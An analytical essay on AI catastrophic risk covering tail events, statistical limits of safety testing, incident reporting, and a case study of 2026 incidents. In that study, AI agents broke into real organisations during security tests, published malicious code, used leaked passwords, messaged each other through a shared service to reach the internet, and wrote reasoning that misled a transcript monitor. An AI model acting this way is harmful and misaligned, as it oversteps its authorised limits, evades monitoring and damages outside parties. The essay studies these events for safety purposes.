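Developers can prepare specific defences against a known danger, for instance by testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. For an unknown danger, Hendrycks advises organisations to "plan to plan" by deciding in advance how the right people would meet and agree on a response. Calling a known danger a black swan could give a company an excuse for not having prepared.

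Some other AI papers blur the distinction. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) rightly notes that regulators often face uncertainty rather than measurable risk, but it illustrates unknown unknowns with catastrophic risks, which researchers have described at length. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist question about whether developers have mitigated potential black swans, but nobody could confidently answer yes about events that nobody has thought of.

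*Position* (2025) argues that black swans are inevitable even in a simple mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions, if the model includes rare transitions. But whoever wrote the rare transition into the model already knows about it, so it can surprise only the agent. The paper is therefore more useful as a warning about what AI agents may fail to expect than as evidence about what people will fail to expect.

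### Grounds for expecting long tails in AI

Hendrycks gives three main reasons to expect tail events or black swans from AI: its systems are complex, new, and highly connected. These indicators don't measure how long the tail is.

Connectedness is the best reason to expect a long tail, because it allows harm to multiply. Suppose that harm starts at size 1 and grows at a constant rate *r* for a time *t*, reaching e^(rt). Suppose also that the rate differs between incidents and follows an exponential distribution, P(r > s) = e^(−λs). Then

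P(X > x) = P(r > ln(x)/t) = x^(−λ/t)

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of λ/t. Taleb and colleagues use it to explain why small differences in a disease's growth rate can produce extreme differences in deaths. If λ is 3, stopping the growth after one unit of time gives an exponent of 3, while stopping it after three units gives an exponent of 1 and an infinite mean. A faster response therefore thins the tail as well as reducing the typical harm.

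The conditions for such spreading exist in AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many businesses at once. But nobody has shown that harm from AI grows according to this formula. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes another possible mechanism, in which random fluctuations near a critical threshold cause sudden jumps and long-tailed damage. Perrier also notes the lack of data on AI risk.

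Complexity gives more reason to expect surprises than to expect huge losses. A complex system can fail in ways that nobody imagined and still do little harm if barriers contain the failure. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar point about nature, where oceans, mountains and deserts stop most local disasters from spreading across the planet.

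Novelty is the weakest of the three reasons. It explains why a short record without catastrophes is not reassuring, but harmless inventions were once new too. AI also keeps changing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so even a long record would describe systems much less capable than current ones.

### Data on the severity of AI incidents

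In the available data, most reported AI incidents are minor and a few are severe. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses its ratings for 1,498 incidents up to June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and 10 were rated 5.

These ratings can't be used to estimate a tail exponent, because they rank incidents without measuring how much more harm one did than another. If an incident rated 5 did five times as much harm as one rated 1, the ten worst would have done far less harm in total than the 1,166 mildest. If it did 10,000 times as much, they would have done about 86 times as much. Earthquake magnitudes raise a similar problem. Hendrycks lists them as long-tailed, but the long tail is in the energy released, which increases about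 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude.

Severe incidents seem to be increasing. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Reports of all AI incidents grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*, so the severe ones apparently grew faster. However, language models assign the tracker's ratings because people cannot keep up with the volume (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

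The larger problem is that the database consists of media reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that it misses many minor events and overrepresents famous ones. They argue that such a database cannot measure risk unless analysts also know how widely each system is used and how often its failures are reported. California provides this information for driverless cars, because companies testing them must report collisions and the distance driven. Even so, individual crashes reveal little about the harm a faulty update to a whole fleet could do.

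*RiskNet* (2026) found a long tail in the number of news reports per incident, across a collection of about 54,000 AI incidents. News coverage may not reflect the harm done, since a celebrity deepfake could attract more of it than a costly failure inside a bank.

Trout and colleagues see signs of longer tails in the worst cases, which went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Their lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. The worst case would also tend to become more severe as use grew, even if the distribution stayed the same. With ten times as many events, the largest would typically be about twice as big if the exponent were 3, and about eight times as big if it were 1.1.

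Insurers need to estimate tail risk to set their prices, but *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that too few AI catastrophes have happened to calculate how often many customers would suffer losses at once. It recommends borrowing estimates from similar events, such as cloud outages. Those estimates are a reasonable starting point for a model going offline, but not for an AI system that acts against its users.

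### The delay fallacy

People who lack good data often argue that they should put off a decision because they will know more later. In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) named this the delay fallacy. Hansson objects that the danger may grow in the meantime. Waiting would also nearly always teach people more, so the argument could postpone action forever.

Waiting for more observations is less useful when a distribution has a long tail, because most new observations are of ordinary events. There is a 90% chance that the next ten events will include none from the largest 1%. Hendrycks gives the example of governments that ignored advice to stockpile protective equipment and then all tried to buy it at once when COVID-19 arrived.

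Curry (2013), in a blog post also called *Fallacies of risk*, replies that each of Hansson's fallacies has a converse. Acting too early can also be a mistake, particularly if the action is expensive or hard to undo. The choice between acting and waiting depends on whether people remain exposed in the meantime. A company can gain information without adding users by delaying a release to run more tests. If it releases the model and delays the safeguards instead, it gains information by exposing the public.

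### The preparedness paradox

Successful precautions can make a danger look imaginary. Taleb imagines a legislator who makes airlines fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 2001. The law prevents the attacks, so nobody learns that it was necessary. Pilots complain about the inconvenience, and voters may remove the legislator for wasting money.

Forecasts can defeat themselves in a similar way. If an epidemiologist predicts many deaths and people respond by avoiding crowds, fewer will die and the prediction will look alarmist. Taleb and colleagues argue that such a forecast is a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, so it is unfair to judge it by what happens after people act.

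The paradox can also make useless precautions look effective, because anyone can claim that a safeguard prevented a disaster that did not happen. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting evidence that does not depend on a disaster. They could record which dangerous actions a monitor blocked, or test similar agents with and without the safeguard in an isolated environment. Forecasters could say in advance what they expect to happen with and without precautions.

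### The argument from ruin

Hendrycks concludes that people facing possible black swans should require evidence of safety instead of waiting for evidence of danger. He compares this to Russian roulette, which sensible people refuse to play even without proof that the gun is loaded. He admits that evidence of safety may be impossible to find. In that case, his rule taken literally would forbid the technology, but he only advises developers to avoid deploying new AI systems on a large scale too early.

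Critics object that this reasoning can justify unlimited caution about anything new. Someone can imagine how almost any invention could cause a global disaster, and no amount of testing can reduce the probability to zero.

Taleb, Read and colleagues answer with an argument about ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Small chances of ruin add up over repeated exposures. If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance, the chance of ruin after 30,000 exposures is about 95%. They also treat the harm from global ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit could outweigh it. On their view, doubts about scientific models should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

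To avoid paralysis, "The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) limits the principle to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through the whole system. Crossing a road is dangerous but falls outside the principle, because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. The paper also excludes small-scale nuclear energy, since its accidents are local and well studied. By this standard, an AI agent that sorts one company's invoices needs ordinary risk management, while a model that could help someone create a pandemic might call for the precautionary principle.

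The limits do not fully answer the objection, because people can disagree about what could spread. Taleb, Read and colleagues placed genetically modified crops under the strict rule in 2014, when they already made up almost 90% of American corn. They would not accept years of safe harvests as strong evidence against their view, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe. This reasoning is consistent, but it leaves supporters of a technology with almost no way to win the argument.

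Refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. If AI could help stop a pandemic that might otherwise end civilisation, both using AI and refusing it would risk infinite harm, which brings back the problem of comparing infinite risks. Taleb, Read and colleagues generally prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention, but people cannot always remove a natural threat.

The argument works better if extinction is treated as a finite harm, because a regulator could then compare its probability with and without a particular use of AI. Irreversibility would still count heavily. For instance, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files people have downloaded, so it should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing the files.

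### Horizon scanning, red teaming and stress tests

Hendrycks recommends red teaming and several other ways to turn black swans into known risks. In horizon scanning, an organisation looks for threats before they arrive. Stress tests show how a system performs under extreme conditions. He also suggests "what if" exercises that question assumptions, and AI simulations that might produce unexpected situations.

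These methods can find dangers that somebody can imagine, including ones that a specialist knows about but managers do not, so they suit Hendrycks's looser kind of black swan. They are much less likely to find Taleb's kind, because the participants may share the same mistaken assumption and prepare for the wrong danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists systematically identifying unprecedented events as an unsolved problem.

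As with STPA, the resulting scenarios come without probabilities. Preparing in detail for one scenario can leave an organisation exposed to another. Taleb gives the example of the Maginot Line. France built it after the First World War along Germany's previous invasion route, and the German army went around it.

Stress tests have an advantage here because they can reveal weakness without identifying its cause. Taleb argues that damage to fragile things grows faster than the size of the shock. A fall from 10 metres, for example, does more than ten times the damage of a fall from 1 metre. An AI company could make 10, 100 and then 1,000 agents fail in an isolated copy of its system. If the damage grew much faster than the number of failed agents, the company would know it needed stronger barriers between agents, even if it could not guess what might make a thousand of them fail at once.

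## Whether these models depend on learning from accidents

Stress tests can expose a weakness before an accident, but the industries behind these accident models also learned a great deal from accidents themselves. Critics therefore doubt that the models can help with a disaster that nobody could study afterwards. Their argument has three steps:

1. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely because investigators studied failures and engineers changed designs, training and procedures in response.
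2. If a catastrophe permanently ended humanity's ability to recover, nobody could study it and apply the lessons.
3. Methods that earned their reputation through investigated failures therefore lack that support for the worst catastrophes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He lists Chernobyl and Bhopal among the disasters from which people learned, by trial and error, how to manage risk. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so he concludes that people must foresee such threats and pay to prevent them.

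Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect people who build superhuman AI to lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They call the period when an AI could not yet overpower humanity "Before" and the period when it could "After". Engineers can experiment freely Before. But according to the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, applying what they learn to the After period requires relying on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable.

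Even if people survive an AI disaster, they might learn little from it. Barkett and colleagues point out that investigators were able to work out what had happened in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, but warn that the causes of a large AI failure might be too obscure to guide reform.

The argument covers three uses of accidents: discovering hazards, estimating how often failures occur, and showing that a safety method works. Without accidents, AI companies can still discover many hazards, but they have much more trouble estimating the rates of rare failures or proving that a method prevents them.

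### Discovering hazards

STPA is designed to anticipate losses, so analysts could use it to produce about 250 loss scenarios for a generic AI company without waiting for any of them to happen. Older industries do not learn only from accidents either. Grey and Segerie observe that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear engineering require extensive testing because their failures can be irreversible.

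Barkett and colleagues recommend another forward-looking method, the pre-mortem. Before a release, a team imagines that the release has gone badly wrong and writes down the decisions that could plausibly have caused the failure.

Bostrom also thinks engineers can prevent some catastrophes without having seen one. He considers tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. Engineers could build robots that cannot copy themselves, or that need a rare material to do so, though he warns that an arms race might lead people to abandon such precautions. An AI company likewise doesn't need an accident to know that an agent without access to a power grid's controls cannot switch the grid off.

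Forward-looking methods still draw on past accidents, because analysts' experience affects which failures they can imagine. The experts who reviewed the Mars Polar Lander put a false landing signal on their fault tree partly because they understood how landing sensors behave. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that are more capable than people.

### Estimating failure rates

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

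(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
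| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

If one failure occurs, the test must be longer, and testers would need about 4.7 million trials to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

In 1993, two papers concluded that testing could not establish the reliability that safety-critical software required. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

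In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) agreed that no existing method could validate such dependability for complex software. But they did not think such strict requirements were absurd, because even a system that fails on average once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

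Correcting faults as they appear helps less and less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, after its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times its average time between failures. After the 130th, the ratio was 70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply apply the old version's record to the corrected one, and the same is true of an updated AI model.

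AI companies do have one advantage, because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete 10 billion hours of testing in just over a year, and three million short tasks are not many for a popular model. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, acknowledge that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure.

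Those doubts are serious for AI. Suppose a model causes harm only when it has an unmonitored way to copy its own files, and that one in 10 million ordinary tasks offers it one. Three million trials would have only a 26% chance of including such a case. The bound of one in a million would still be correct for ordinary tasks. But if the company later gave its agents wider access and such cases became 1,000 times as common, the rate of harm would rise to one in 10,000.

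Evidence other than failure-free trials can help with simple components. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that a piece of software has no faults, and a mathematical proof can support that estimate. This could work for a small program that blocks an agent's network traffic, but not for the large model behind the agent.

### Showing that a method works

Researchers would need even more evidence to show that a design method reliably produces safe systems, because they would have to test many systems built with it, each for an impractically long time. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can expose a poor method but cannot confirm that a method achieves extremely high reliability.

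In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. This refuted the common assumption that separately written versions can back each other up because they fail independently. If the versions had passed, the experiment would have revealed little about software that fails once in a billion hours.

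*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the practices such standards recommend improved the chances of success.

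Yet as Strigini (2025) points out, scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, so a system can be safe even if nobody could prove it beforehand. Aviation only partly answers the critics, because the industry combined careful design with corrections after crashes, and it survived every crash. Its record doesn't show how safe careful design alone would have made the first aircraft of each type.

### Organisations that could not afford trial and error

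Some organisations seem to stay safe without learning from disasters. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trial and error is often the best way to manage risk. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini disagreed in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), an early paper on high-reliability organisations. They described organisations, such as air traffic control, where the harm from a single error could outweigh anything learned from it.

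But aircraft carriers, one of the main examples in this research, came from a navy with a long history of accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy's fleet was larger in 1954, so the rate of losses fell by less than these totals suggest. When the Berkeley researchers arrived in the 1980s, crews were already following procedures that earlier accidents had shaped, so they may have needed less trial and error of their own.

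A mathematical paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), reaches a similar result for AI agents. It notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. The paper drops this assumption and gives the agent a mentor to ask for help. Under certain standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help. Unlike new sailors, people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves would have no mentor with experience of that task.

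Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because there has never been an accidental nuclear war and the US military learned from near misses. After the B-52 crash near Thule in 1968, it ended its routine flights of bombers carrying nuclear weapons. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning computers as a large Soviet attack, and the military then built a separate site for such tests. About seven months after that false alarm, a faulty computer chip caused another. Each near miss helped officers remove a particular cause, but they still did not know how many others remained.

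### Small accidents as precursors

Small AI accidents might serve as precursors, which are events that follow part of the path to a larger accident and so can warn of it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer called for clearer instructions, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before they made a similar mistake 18 months later.

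The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyses precursors systematically. Its analysts take a real event, mark the failed parts in a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They count an event as a precursor if the chance of damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million.

An AI company could use a similar method. Suppose its agents exceed their permissions 200 times in a year. An automatic monitor misses 10 of those cases, but human reviewers catch all 10. From 10 cases, the company can be 95% confident only that reviewers miss no more than about 26% of the cases the monitor misses, which could mean up to 2.6 serious accidents a year. If the company then staged 3,000 realistic cases and the reviewers caught them all, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%, or one serious accident a century.

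This calculation helps only if the small incidents share causes with the catastrophe. The GPT-2 accident is a useful precursor because a faulty reward and an unattended training run could also cause trouble with a much more dangerous model. A chatbot inventing a refund policy is much weaker evidence of whether an agent would disable its monitors.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related distinction between misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, and mistakes, in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm the developer did not intend. The paper expects ordinary safety engineering and more capable models to reduce the risk from mistakes. Small mistakes can be good precursors of large ones, but they are poorer precursors of misalignment.

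The AI system must also behave the same way when it becomes more capable or when the stakes rise. A relief valve sticks the same way whether the reactor is at 9% or full power, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. A monitor's success against clumsy deception is weak evidence that it would catch skilful deception.

Bad behaviour in small incidents is therefore more informative than good behaviour. Developers have a clear reason to worry if a model deceives its users when little is at stake, but a weaker reason for confidence if it behaves honestly. They had clear reason to worry after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Developers can strengthen the evidence from good behaviour by testing whether misbehaviour increases as the apparent stakes rise, and across several generations of models, but they cannot safely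 test the case in which a model could really take control.

### Whether ordinary learning will be enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to learn. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because people and institutions change slowly, especially where safety is critical. They favour resilience, meaning policies that help society absorb harm and adapt, over drastic measures against one predicted catastrophe.

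Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would give a dangerously misaligned system great power without seeing warning signs first. Organisations normally require a system to perform well in less important work before they trust it with more. An AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would probably fail at that stage. Their argument is less convincing for a system that behaves well to gain more power.

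Other critics question whether AI has a single fatal threshold. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss reactor and spacecraft accidents but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. It argues that leaving out these successes makes sense only if one step would end everything, and that experience with AI so far does not suggest this. In the comments, a defender of the book replied that even gradual progress eventually leads from failures people can study to a point where "failure kills the observer".

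Both points can be true. Gradual progress makes each step smaller, so engineers can apply earlier lessons to conditions closer to those they have already seen. But at some point they may still have to rely on a lesson in conditions that nobody has observed. A review in Lawfare treats what will happen before the first superhuman AI as an open question that the book does not settle.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book on different grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that its prediction can't be falsified. If good behaviour by today's models could never count as evidence that later ones will be safe, it would be hard to say what could. A strict version of this view would also make bad behaviour by today's models weak evidence that later ones will be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need grounds for their prediction besides the fact that nobody can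 test it safely.

An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies rejects the critics' second step, claiming that humanity is strong enough to recover from any error made in the normal advance of technology. Past recoveries offer limited support for this claim, because if humanity had failed to recover, no one would be alive to record it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on how cautiously organisations give AI systems more power. Anthropic may have extended Claude's access to its internal services because Claude had proved reliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the company may also have read too much into a period without disaster. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successful releases as precedent but not as proof of safety. They want developers to produce new evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and someone independent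 to have the power to stop the release.

### Incident reporting schemes

Companies can learn from each other's precursors only if they hear about them. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

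The crash helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses confidentially. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

AI reporting schemes concentrate more on serious harm:

| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | Coverage of near misses |
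|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Aviation workers, voluntarily | 10 days to qualify for a waived penalty | Broad |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Narrow |
| European Union's code of practice | Developers that signed the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Some security breaches, such as a model copying itself out of the company |
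| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly using news reports | None | Only those that become public |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Short deadlines help officials respond to an emergency, but they do little to help other developers learn if those developers never see the report. California plans to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. By the time a summary appears, a developer may have released several new models with the same weakness.

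Barkett and colleagues recommend a no-fault reporting system for AI modelled on the ASRS, alongside independent investigations like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air crashes and publishes its findings in full. AI investigators would sometimes have to withhold details, because a full account of how an agent escaped its restrictions could help an attacker or, if it entered training data, a later model. They could publish the general cause immediately and give the technical details only to developers that need to fix the same weakness.

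## The 2026 AI test incidents read through each model

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts detailed enough to test each accident model on the same events. Anthropic's four incidents are the main example here because they began in similar conditions but unfolded differently.

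### The Anthropic incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses them before a release to measure hacking ability, so it turns off the safeguards against misuse. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but they set no limits on where it could search. Claude did have internet access, which neither company had realised.

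Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's longer analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

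| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's details | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user records | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
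| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python software, then used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing more |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had also identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

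### Similar events elsewhere

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside organisation during an Irregular test. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) describes another Irregular test, in May, in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems but reportedly retrieved no information. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names an OpenAI model.

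Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. This explains the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic's other three incidents happened in different exercises, so the wider fault was the open connection.

The agents in OpenAI's best-known incident started without an open internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they were supposed to work separately but began leaving each other messages in a shared service for downloading software. They found previously unknown security flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test.

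In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, although none escaped the test environment. Blocking internet access would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but some tests require it, and models can misbehave in those tests too.

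### Layers with a shared assumption

In the Swiss cheese model, the open connection is the obvious hole. As at Bhopal, most of the possible safeguards were not in use. Anthropic admits that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It could also have checked the connection before each run, set limits in the instructions and used live monitors that could stop a run.

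The remaining layers also shared a cause of failure, the mistaken belief that the test was sealed. This belief weakened containment, monitoring and the model's own judgement. Because people thought the test was sealed, it seemed safe to turn off the misuse safeguards and review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The belief was also written into Claude's instructions as fact, which gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

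Reviewing a sample of transcripts was a particularly weak safeguard against such rare events. Six of the seven runs were among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed. If reviewers had read a random 1% of those transcripts, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic later tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
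|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's check on each action | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged it, mainly because the model had noted the harm |

The top row offers limited reassurance, because those classifiers react to the exercise's instructions and would have blocked the legitimate test as well. The transcript monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is more worrying, because the model's bad reasoning made a hole in the next layer. The monitor read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and treated that description as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results,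 the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

### An empty right side

A bow-tie diagram could have Claude's arrival on the real internet as its central event. The causes on the left would include the open connection and exercises that Claude could not finish. In three of the four incidents, Claude looked outside only after getting stuck. One target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Claude had accidentally made another unreachable. Preventive barriers would include testing the connection and checking that each exercise could still be solved.

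The right side would contain the attacks on outsiders and the barriers against them, such as live monitoring and a way to abandon the task. Anthropic had very few of these barriers. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its exercise, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. In the Mythos 5 case, PyPI's own security system removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them.

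Drawing this diagram before the tests would have shown how much depended on the connection being closed, but not that the same false assumption affected barriers on both sides.

### Whose process model was wrong

An analyst using STPA would focus on the decision to start a test with safeguards off. This control action was unsafe only because the environment had internet access. Anthropic's process model was wrong about that access, and none of the feedback the company received would have corrected the error. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says some realistic tests need controlled internet access, and it now plans to document each set-up more clearly with its customers. An analyst using STPA would have asked which company had to confirm the connection before every run. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised the same control action in a letter asking Meta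 how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests.

Claude was also a controller, because it chose which systems to attack. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company it had found as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. When researchers replayed the transcript and asked about both points, it called the company real in 89% of answers and claimed authorisation in 75%. They then reran the attack and found that adding further evidence that the company was real made no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which Claude touched the real system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction cut it to zero.

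Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its surroundings were real, so a notice about permission addresses a different error. Researchers also tried reminding it to stay within the exercise. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. STPA classifies this as a control action that stops too soon. Possible fixes are to repeat the limits throughout a long run or enforce them outside the model.

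### Complexity and coupling

Perrow would probably not have called the open connection a normal accident, because people could have found it with a simple check. The Mythos 5 incident comes closer, because its parts interacted in a way no designer had planned. A document in the fictional company included instructions for staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude published malicious code under that name, security companies' scanners installed it automatically, and one scanner leaked a password.

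Coupling was tight once the package was public, because outside machines installed it before anyone could intervene. Before that, Claude had spent most of a long session looking for ways to register an account, so a person watching the run would have had hours to stop it.

The Hugging Face incident has more of the complexity that Perrow described, because agents in separate tests influenced one another through a service meant for something else. It is still a doubtful example of tight coupling, because OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, two months before the break-in. The Foundation for American Innovation's label of "normal accident" therefore fits the agents' interactions better than the company's slow response.

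Perrow's remedy would be to disconnect such tests completely or give up the most dangerous ones. But Irregular argues that attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. A developer could run most tests offline and allow internet access only in a few that people watch throughout.

### Missed warnings

A high-reliability organisation would have had a good chance of catching the problem early. The Opus 4.6 run was in January, before any of the other incidents. Staff preoccupied with failure would have wanted to know why a model had asked eight times to stop, and could have discovered the open connection months earlier. An organisation sensitive to operations would have assigned someone to watch runs that lasted more than a day.

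OpenAI missed clearer warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After agents overloaded the service and caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not understand why the messages mattered. The company resumed its tests on 7 July. The people who knew about the board had not fully informed those deciding whether to restart, which is the weakness Hendrycks identifies in deference to expertise.

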